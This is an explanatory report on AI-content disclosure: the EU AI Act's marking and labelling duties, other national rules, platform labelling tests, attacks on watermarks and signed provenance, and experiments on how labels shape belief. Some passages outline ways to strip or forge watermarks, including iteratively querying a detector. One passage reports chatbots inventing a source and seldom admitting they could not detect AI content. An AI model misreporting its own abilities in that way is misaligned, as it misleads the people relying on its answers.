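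Another reply is that the penalty will fade as AI use becomes normal. Butler and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, randomly assigning the stated AI use and the author's seniority. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how competent the author seemed, whereas a junior title lowered the ratings. Nearly 98 per cent of these engineers used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues also summarise an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where engineers who used AI were rated 9 per cent lower on competence. That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

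The Microsoft result is encouraging but narrow. The disclosure was a line in a commit note, and the researchers did not check how many reviewers noticed it. Written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases with the disclosure and 7 of 236 without it. The study also did not test how reviewers treat non-native or disabled authors.

Masnick's objection is strong against a visible yes-or-no label and weaker against a hidden watermark that few people can check. It matters most in schools, which can apply for access to Anthropic's detector. A student who drafts an essay in Vietnamese and has Claude translate it will have a fully watermarked essay, while a classmate who has Claude correct a few weak sentences may have no watermark in theirs. A positive result gives a teacher reason to ask how the student used AI, but it doesn't prove cheating.

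### Does showing the location help reviewers?

Few experiments have tested whether people find more errors when they can see which parts AI changed. *Beyond the Chat* comes closest with its study of InkSync, which gave 35 participants six minutes at a time to customise travel agency emails. The researchers had instructed the AI to include subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions.

With no support, participants kept out 23 per cent of the inaccurate edits. When the editor warned them about new information and offered search queries to check it, they kept out 44 per cent. When another participant then reviewed the finished email in the highlighted audit view, the two stages together prevented or detected 73 per cent.

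That is a large improvement, but it can't all be attributed to highlighting. The auditors also had the search queries, and the researchers had told them to verify every piece of AI text. Nobody audited the same emails without highlights. The emails were short, and each check took 44 seconds on average, which would add up in a long document.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, isolated the label's effect better. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing code in which some segments carried a highlighted notice that AI had generated them, although people had written all of the code. Participants looked at labelled segments for up to 60 per cent longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read them no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but chose not to measure who spotted them, so it is unclear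 whether the extra time was useful.

Just knowing that AI was involved can help. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found that developers often failed to recognise AI-written code unless told, and that telling them improved their checking and repairs. The experiment had only 28 participants and compared disclosure with no disclosure, so it did not test whether a precise mark helps more than a vague one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists the effect of provenance traces on code review as a question for future research.

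Disclosure can also change how people edit without making them better at it. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), editors with at least a master's degree restructured AI-written abstracts less and swapped individual words more when they knew AI had written them. This is a problem when an abstract's argument is flawed and needs restructuring.

Highlighting AI edits might even draw reviewers' attention away from mistakes that people made themselves. In an earlier InkSync study, 6 per cent of the emails that participants edited without a conversational AI contained a major factual error, compared with 15 per cent of those edited with one.

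## What the law requires to be marked and labelled

For years, AI companies decided whether to mark their systems' output. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act made marking a legal duty on 2 August 2026, and China, California and India have adopted their own rules. The case for disclosure assumes first that people who use AI, or their tools, mark its involvement. These laws require such marking, but each covers only some content and some of the people who make it.

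### Who marks and who labels

Article 50 places duties on providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the images, audio, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate, and give people a way to detect it. They must also let people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. Deployers must put a visible or audible notice on deepfakes, and on AI-written or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

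For the flood photograph, the company that makes the fill tool is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), readers must be able to notice a label without special software, so the newspaper cannot rely on the tool's hidden mark. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

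Legally, a "deepfake" is any AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, even if nobody meant to deceive. The Commission also counts subjects that could plausibly exist, so an AI picture of an invented flooded street may be a deepfake, while one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

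Many people who spread AI content have no duty under Article 50. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media does not have to label it, although the provider of the tool still has to mark it. An organisation that only passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer either. On this reading, RTL and DW had no duty to label the SalamPix pictures of Iran, because they had no control over the AI that made them. Other media rules may still require a label. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to.

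The marking requirement applies to open-source AI systems, but not to developers who publish only a model without a complete system around it. The Commission only encourages these developers to build in marking. This leaves a gap in the rules for models whose watermarks are already the easiest to avoid.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. Deployers got no grace period. Deepfakes made before 2 August do not need a label, but text written before that date does if someone publishes it afterwards and no exemption applies.

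National authorities handle most enforcement. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to these authorities, so readers can report a missing label, but not an error in the content.

### What counts as ordinary editing

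Providers do not have to mark the results of "standard editing", or of changes that leave the input and its meaning substantially as they were. The Commission's examples include these:

| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text |
| Translating a text | Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Reducing noise or sharpening a picture for clarity | Replacing an object in a way that changes a picture's meaning |
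| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | Imitating a particular person's voice |

The law firm Covington reported that the draft guidelines had required marks on translations and colourised photographs. The final version is less strict about cases such as a reporter having a chatbot translate her own article. But providers may still mark more than the law requires, so the burden on people who write in a second language comes partly from how companies build their watermarks.

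The test depends on whether an edit affects meaning, style or intent. This is more sensible than counting changed words or pixels, but harder to apply. Sharpening is exempt if it doesn't change the substance of a picture, but sharpening a frame of Alex Pretti's shooting removed one figure's head. A toolmaker cannot know in advance which pictures its software will alter in this way. If it marks every sharpened picture to be safe, photographers will face the problem they had with Meta's "Made with AI" label.

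The flood photograph is a borderline case. Replacing the van with more water makes the flood look slightly larger, so the fill tool should probably mark the result. The newspaper must also label the picture if the edit makes it a deepfake. The Commission considers removing a passer-by a minor change in many pictures, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images may mislead people about their authenticity. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) predicted that such case-by-case judgements would leave some legal uncertainty until authorities begin to enforce the rules.

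The Commission exempts some output from the marking duty regardless of its content. Very short text, such as an image caption, is exempt, so the chatbot's sentence about 1998 needs no mark. Program code is also exempt, including comments written in ordinary language.

Deployers must disclose deepfakes even in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) suggests putting the disclosure in a film's end credits or an exhibition's notes. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

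### Human review in place of a label

A publisher does not have to label AI text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it before publication, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission requires reviewers to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. An editor must have the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its sources are trustworthy. A spelling check does not qualify, and neither does a review by a second AI system followed by a quick human look at the grammar. The publisher loses the exemption if an AI tool makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

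If an editor checks the flood caption against the water authority's page, finds nothing there about 1998 and cuts the clause that mentions it, the newspaper can publish the caption without a label. Readers are better off with this corrected caption than with the original and a label. If the editor only moves a comma, the newspaper must label the caption.

There is a good case for this exemption, because one competent check protects every reader, whereas a label leaves readers to check for themselves. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to review content, since doing so avoids the stigma of a label.

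Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article is human work, carefully checked AI text, or AI text that somebody approved without checking. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, requires publishers to identify who is responsible and document how they organise reviews. But they need not record the review of each text, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). News media can rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). An inspector could therefore confirm that a newspaper has a sound review policy without learning whether anybody checked a particular article.

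The exemption covers only text. If the altered flood photograph counts as a deepfake, the newspaper must label it even if an editor has examined it carefully.

Article 14 of the AI Act contains a separate and more direct duty of human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system. A July 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

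### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

The Code's drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets Article 50's requirement that marks be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Most content therefore needs two layers: signed, time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark. One layer is enough for an AI system built into a closed physical product, such as a car's navigation system, and for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata.

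The Code calls for "secure and tamper-evident" time-stamping but does not name a metadata standard. IPTC argues that only C2PA fits the Code's description, but an attacker can swap C2PA timestamps.

For text, the Code requires a watermark only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. This is reasonable because short passages can hold little of a watermark's signal. But it exempts a chatbot's 100-word warning about tap water, which could easily mislead a town if false. Even just above the threshold, detectors miss some marked passages.

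Providers must also offer a detector, normally free of charge. Freshfields notes that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for unusually heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations always get free access.

According to DLA Piper, providers can restrict text detectors to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable, which may leave ordinary readers without access. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. The guidelines also define "first exposure" to a mark as the moment when somebody opens the detector to verify the content, so a reader who suspects nothing is never exposed to the mark under this definition.

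By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that fact-checkers no longer have to try each one in turn. Signatories can route queries through a common interface, add a public signpost to the content that points to the right detector, run a shared detector, or use another method that works comparably well. No common benchmarks exist yet for how well a mark must survive editing, so Garina expects providers to rely on their own tests at first.

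The Code offers deployers three free icons. The basic one shows the letters "AI", the second adds that AI generated the content, and the third adds that AI modified it. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's advice on the icons, gives the example of an authentic photograph of an empty flat that somebody has furnished with AI, which would get the "modified" icon. The flood photograph would get the same icon if it needs a label.

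But the newspaper could use the basic icon instead. The first draft of the Code required deployers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, and the final version dropped that requirement. This spares editors many arguments about where assistance ends, but it also makes the word "modified" optional, and that word could stop readers from assuming that AI invented the whole flood. Making it optional looks like a mistake, because icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice in the EU's own user tests.

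The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 to the section for deployers. xAI, which makes Grok, is not on the providers' list but must still comply with Article 50.

### China, California and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. India amended its rules for online intermediaries, such as social networks, in February 2026.

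| | Who must act | What content counts | What people must be able to see or hear | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Providers and professional deployers | Images, audio, video and text | Labels on deepfakes and on unreviewed text of public interest | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| **China** | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Images, audio, video, text and virtual scenes | Labels on content that could confuse the public, and notices on platforms | Penalties under existing laws |
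| **California** | Providers with over a million monthly users; AB 853 adds large platforms and hosts of AI systems from 2027 and camera makers from 2028 | Images, audio and video | A label if the user chooses one | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| **India** | Online intermediaries, including those that offer AI tools, with extra duties for large social networks | Realistic images, audio and video | A prominent label or spoken notice | Loss of legal protection for content that users post |

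China places the most duties on platforms. A platform that finds an AI mark in a file's metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI was involved, the notice describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself detects signs of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. These notices give viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is, which none of the EU's icons do. Users can also ask an AI service for content without a visible label, but the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

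California relies mainly on hidden marks, which must contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. The EU's guidelines, by contrast, do not require a full history of the content, and they advise against processing information about its creator to mark it. AB 853 also covers genuine pictures by requiring camera makers to let users record where a picture came from.

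India's draft rules would have required a label covering at least a tenth of a picture. The final rules require only that the label be prominent, and they exempt routine editing done in good faith.

Most of these rules do not require the chatbot's flood caption to be marked or labelled. California's and India's rules do not cover text, and the EU exempts captions from marking and requires no label if an editor has reviewed them. Only China's rules might require a visible notice on the caption.

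None of the four requires an AI answer to cite its sources. In the EU, a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user does not need a label, because nobody has published it. The provider has to make sure the user knows that an AI system is answering, which the European Commission hopes will prevent overreliance, but it does not have to show where the claim about 1998 came from. Article 50 comes closest to requiring sources in its exemption for reviewed text, where an editor's control includes checking that the sources are trustworthy. The publisher is responsible for that check, not the chatbot's maker.

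## Whether the mark reaches the viewer, and what its absence means

The third claim in the case for disclosure is that the mark reaches the person judging the content. Article 50 places no duty on social platforms, where many people come across AI content. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have tested the claim by posting AI-made pictures and videos, most of them marked, and checking whether a label appeared.

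### Posting AI content to social platforms

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

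Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger test the same month and found labels on 169 of its 516 posts. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. An Adobe director who works on C2PA told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second round of tests in March 2026, with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Results varied by generator, platform and even the device used for the upload. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI item. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, which Meta had marked with a standard metadata field instead of a Content Credential.

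The newest test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), covers the most generators. The researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks. The researchers posted the files to four platforms in September 2026 and checked for labels a day later.

| Test | Posts | Share labelled |
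|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 on 5 platforms | 33% overall; the best, Pinterest, 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 items on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 on 4 platforms | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

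Labelling has probably improved, but it is uncertain by how much. Instagram, for example, labelled 14 per cent of 105 images from three companies' tools in one test and 82 per cent of 17 files from ten companies' tools in a later one, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

The remaining failures are hard to explain by technical limits. TikTok missed both OpenAI files and X missed both Adobe files, although a free public tool could read the credentials in all four. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original metadata was gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still find their own signals. So a mark can survive a platform's processing without any viewer learning about it.

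Some labels are also easy to miss. In a wider sample of 10,722 posts, 40 per cent of Instagram's AI labels and 18 per cent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

Upload tests make labeling easier for platforms because the testers leave the marks in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts by other people, 400 of which they found by searching for words such as "war", "storm" and "trump". Among those 400, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

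The law may push platforms to do better. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the ways the largest platforms can reduce the risks they create, but does not make the labels compulsory. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show it to users and, where feasible, keep it in the file, as Young and colleagues explain. Morgan Lewis notes in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that only state authorities can enforce the Californian rules, so a user who never sees a label cannot sue.

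### What a missing label proves

Suppose AI made 40 per cent of the 1,000 posts in a feed. The platform labels 30 per cent of the AI-made posts and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the human-made ones.

| | Label | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-made** | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| **Human-made** | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| **Total** | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

Of the 126 labelled posts, 120 are AI-made, so a label raises the probability of AI origin from 40 to about 95 per cent. Of the 874 unlabelled posts, 280 are AI-made, so a missing label lowers the probability only to about 32 per cent. In general, if p is the share of posts that are AI-made, c the share of those that get a label, and f the share of human posts that get one by mistake, then:

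P(AI-made, given no label) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Wider coverage mainly makes a missing label more informative. If the platform labelled 60 per cent of AI-made posts, roughly the rate in the September upload test, an unlabelled post would have a 21 per cent chance of being AI-made. At 90 per cent coverage, the chance would be 6 per cent. The chance that a labelled post is AI-made would hardly change, rising from 95 to 98 per cent. It depends much more on how common AI content is, as with the detector results on DW's agency images.

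These figures hold only if every AI-made post is equally likely to get a label, but people who want to deceive can remove the marks. Suppose deceivers made 40 of the 400 AI posts and none of these gets a label, and the platform labels 90 per cent of the other 360. Deceptive AI posts then make up about 6 per cent of the 676 unlabelled posts, compared with 4 per cent of the whole feed. So better labelling of honest AI content makes an unlabelled post less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be an AI-made deception. This matters because some readers trust unlabelled items more.

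A mark can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as a screenshot or, as Anthropic notes, because a model wrote the text before marking began. Its absence is strong evidence only when the mark would almost certainly be there otherwise. For example, if a newspaper signs every photograph it publishes, an unsigned picture with its logo deserves suspicion.

### When two marks disagree

Signed metadata and watermarks can contradict each other in the same file. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately made such files for *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with an open model and hid a watermark in each one to identify it as AI-made. Then they signed each image with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor". They only had to leave out the field that discloses AI generation, and did not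 have to break any encryption.

All 500 images passed both checks. The Content Credentials Verify site, which does not check for watermarks, showed one of them as edited by a person, with no mention of AI. Its only warning was that the certificate came from an unrecognised issuer, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves.

That warning limits what the experiment proves, since a validator that accepts only trusted signers would have rejected the files. The manifest was also incomplete. C2PA's guidance requires a program to record that it opened an existing file, and the template the researchers published records only the edit. But a program that follows the guidance could produce much the same contradiction. Taking a screenshot of an AI picture removes its credential. An editing program that later opens the screenshot will accurately record that it opened an existing picture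 and edited it, with no sign that AI was involved.

Nemecek and colleagues propose running both checks and comparing the results. Their combined check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including copies that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The perfect score depends heavily on the strong watermark they chose, and they controlled both the signing and the detection. Still, the comparison takes little work, and it is odd that public tools don't make it.

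A contradiction between the marks is a good reason to investigate a picture, but it does not show which mark is right. The researchers call a file with a valid signature, an AI watermark and no disclosure of AI an "authenticated fake". That term is accurate only if the watermark is right. If the official who forged a watermark to deny the flood also exported the picture from a program that signs edits, the joint check would label that genuine picture an authenticated fake too.

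### Microsoft's reversal scenarios

Young and colleagues study "reversal" attacks, one of which discredits a genuine photograph by making a trivial AI edit to it. An attacker can also make an AI picture look authentic by stripping its manifest and watermark, adding a statement that a camera took it, and signing it with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this only if somebody has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date.

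An attacker can also, without a stolen key, change the date in a genuine photograph's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster seems to be happening now. Any site that displays unsigned metadata will show the false date. Young and colleagues warn that California's rule for platforms could make this attack more common, because some widely adopted metadata standards don't use signatures.

An attacker can use an accurate detector result to discredit a genuine photograph. For example, the attacker feeds a real photograph of a flood into an image generator and asks for a near-copy. A detector correctly reports that the copy is synthetic, and the attacker publishes that result as proof that the original is fake.

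### Showing the public only what is certain

To reduce such confusion, Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. They worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that 20 were good enough. These come down to two cases:

1. The file still has its manifest, the signature is valid, and the hash matches the file.
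2. The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

Forensic investigators would also see weaker results, such as a similar fingerprint or a watermark in a file that has since changed. If a tool does show these to the public, it should clearly separate them from the certain ones.

The proposal handles the trivial edit well because the manifest can show where the edit was made. The manifest would not show the false date in unsigned metadata.

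But the public would get no result for most of what it sees. A compressed upload no longer matches the hash, so even an intact watermark would not count. The falsified picture that Annie Lab traced through heavily reprocessed copies would probably have produced no public result, although Google's mark was still detectable. This rule seems too strict for a watermark with a very low false positive rate. It would be accurate and useful to tell viewers that a tool had found Google's AI watermark and that the file had changed since it was signed.

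Missing credentials could also cast doubt on genuine pictures. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware. They expect people to grow more sceptical of media without credentials as credentials become more common. This would hurt people who record human rights abuses on whatever device they have, and film-makers who remove credentials for their own safety. Young and colleagues suggest that tools might eventually need to indicate when provenance "cannot be asserted", and that viewers would then need other evidence. Fact-checkers already rely on other evidence, as AFP did with the picture of the pilot in Kuwait.

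### The liar's dividend

People caught out by genuine evidence can benefit from this scepticism by calling the evidence fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Their main result, as Williamson summarises it in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, was that politicians who falsely called a true scandal "fake news" kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked on voters of different parties but was less successful against video evidence. In another experiment, fact-checking could cancel the politician's gain.

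The weaker effect for video may not last. AI video has become much more convincing since the study first appeared in 2024, which makes it easier to believe that a real recording is fake.

Schiff and colleagues propose two ways a politician could benefit from falsely calling a real recording fake. The lie could make people unsure what happened, or it could rally the politician's core supporters against opponents. A signature on the recording would help reduce the uncertainty by giving doubtful voters a reason to believe it. It would probably do little to stop the rallying, since loyal supporters may not care about the signature. The experiments compared politicians' responses and did not test signed against unsigned evidence, so the effect of credentials remains a guess.

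Young and colleagues call a digital signature on the original file "the only trustable protection" against false claims that the file is fake. This is a strong argument for cameras that sign their recordings. But as more people use these cameras, it becomes easier for a liar to dismiss a recording that has no signature.

### Who can use a detector

A viewer who sees no label can sometimes run a detector. California has required large AI providers to offer one since 2 August 2026, and the EU gave systems already on the market until December. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports an August check of 13 companies, carried out with WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the images made with its own tool.

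Access also depends on the kind of content. Anybody can use OpenAI's tool for checking images, or ask Google's Gemini to look for SynthID. Anthropic has a free public checker for Content Credentials in files, but only approved organisations can check text for Claude's watermark.

Providers have good reason to be careful about opening their detectors, because attackers can use them to remove marks. The attacker makes a small change to a marked picture, submits it, and keeps the change if the detector's score falls. After enough rounds, the detector no longer finds the mark. A forger can use the same method in reverse, keeping the changes that raise the score of an unmarked picture.

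For detectors that look for general signs of AI, Young and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and withholding scores. The same limits would slow attacks on watermark detectors, but would also make the detectors harder for outside testers and ordinary viewers to use. For image watermarks, a public tool that gives a yes-or-no answer and limits queries looks like a reasonable compromise.

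### Detectors that need no mark

If a picture comes from an open model that adds no watermark, detectors that judge the content alone are often the only option. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95 per cent accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. They cite research in which more than 30 per cent of the images that off-the-shelf detectors flagged on difficult tests were genuine. In other research, attacks reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70 per cent, and sometimes below 30. Pictures in which AI filled only one area, such as the flood photograph, are also harder to detect.

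Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the AI-made and the human-made posts in the feed of 1,000. It would miss 20 of the 400 AI-made posts and clear 570 of the 600 human ones, so a post it cleared would have about a 3 per cent chance of being AI-made. That is far better evidence than a missing label. But if attackers cut the detection rate to 30 per cent, the detector would miss 280 AI-made posts and the chance would rise to 33 per cent, making a clear result no better evidence than a missing label in the first example.

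Young and colleagues point out that as detectors improve, people will trust them more, so a missed fake will do more harm. They therefore see detectors as a last resort for experts who know how the tools fail.

Text detectors miss most light AI editing. In June 2026, Indicator reported that one of them, Pangram, also often misclassified AI-written verse.

Some people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots on Sora videos. Even when the videos still had Sora's visible watermark, Grok failed to identify 30 per cent of them as AI-made and ChatGPT failed on 7.5 per cent, while Gemini identified them all, according to The Decoder. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", an organisation that does not exist. NewsGuard found that the chatbots seldom disclosed that they could not detect AI content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5 per cent of tests,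 Gemini in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent.

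## How AI labels change what people believe

The fourth claim in the case for disclosure is that a label improves people's judgement, meaning their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A platform can detect that AI made a picture and label it clearly without improving its users' judgement. Many experiments measure only whether people believe labelled content less. Reducing belief is easier than improving judgement, and it does harm when the content is true.

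### Lower belief and better judgement

Suppose a woman reads 100 true posts and 100 false ones about a flood, and believes 70 of the true posts and 50 of the false ones. The next day, the site puts a general warning about AI at the top of the page. The warning makes her more suspicious of everything, so she believes 50 true posts and 30 false ones from a similar batch. She now believes 20 fewer false posts, but also 20 fewer true ones.

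Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates suspicion from discernment. The hit rate is the share of true claims that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims that she accepts. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.3) is −0.52. Somebody who accepts true and false claims at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

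| | True posts believed | False posts believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 50% | 0.52 |
| More suspicious of everything | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |
| Better at telling them apart | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

A second number, the response bias, measures how reluctant a person is to accept anything. It is calculated as c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2. The warning moves the woman's bias from −0.26 to 0.26 while her sensitivity stays the same. An experiment that uses only false posts measures only the false alarm rate, so it would record the same 20-point improvement whether she had become better at telling true posts from false ones or just more suspicious of all posts.

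### Labels on misleading pictures

The largest study of labels on AI images, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), has this limitation. It consisted of two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some posts had no label, and the rest had one of several labels. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

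Averaged over all the labels, belief fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 puts the typical person who saw a label at about the 40th percentile of those who saw none. The plain AI label did less than this average suggests:

| Label | Fall in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | 0.14 |
| "False" | 0.23 |
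| "Manipulated" | 0.27 |
| AI-generated and "could mislead people" (second experiment) | 0.34 |

The difference between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not. Software that finds a watermark can add the "AI-Generated" label automatically. The label that lowered belief the most also warned that the picture could mislead people, and somebody has to judge that from what the picture is being used to claim. That label therefore depends on fact-checking as well as provenance.

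The plain AI label had no detectable effect in either experiment on whether people intended to share, like or comment on the post. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that this may suit a platform that wants the label to change beliefs without changing engagement, but not one that wants to discourage people from interacting with unreliable posts. The label also didn't make people more likely to look for further information, which is more troubling because a reader who believes a post slightly less but doesn't want to check it won't find out what is wrong with it.

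*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten labels on 911 people, varying the tone, colour and icon, position and amount of detail. The labels made people more likely to think that AI had made or edited the content, but did not significantly change liking, commenting or sharing. How much people trusted a label depended on its design. Design also mattered in the EU's own user tests, where icons with an explicit word were clearer, though making AI's involvement clear is a more modest goal than improving judgement.

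People also overlook labels. Some respondents in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments said they hadn't noticed the small banner under the image, even though they saw only one post. When people do notice a label, they divide their attention between it and the picture. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found in a laboratory test with 30 people that they looked at labelled faces more often than unlabelled ones, but more briefly each time, and total viewing time did not increase.

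### When some of the claims are true

Researchers have to include true claims and human-made images to find out whether labels improve judgement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) included both in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 posts each, six for each combination of a true or false claim and an AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image and on nothing else. For another group, the labelling was wrong on a third of the posts.

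The researchers considered three ways in which labels might work. They might remind people to think about whether each post is true, which would improve judgements of all 24. They might have this effect only on the posts that carry them. Or people might take a label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true", without thinking any harder about the claim. The results mostly matched this last pattern:

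| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

The benefit was small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. Overall sensitivity (d′) was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 for the two groups that saw them.

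Participants in all groups leaned towards disbelief, with an average response bias of 0.47. Estimating from this bias and the sensitivities, a typical participant would accept about 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones without labels, and about 40 and 25 per cent with them.

The fall in d′ was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so this one experiment is weak evidence that labels worsen people's judgement, and it provides no evidence that they improve it. Wrong labels don't seem to explain the fall, because d′ did not differ detectably between the group with accurate labels and the group with some wrong ones.

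About 76 per cent of participants who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms, and 58 per cent thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little. Participants were also suspicious of the labels. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67 per cent said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. Höltervennhoff and colleagues worry that people will overestimate how well labels protect them and be disappointed.

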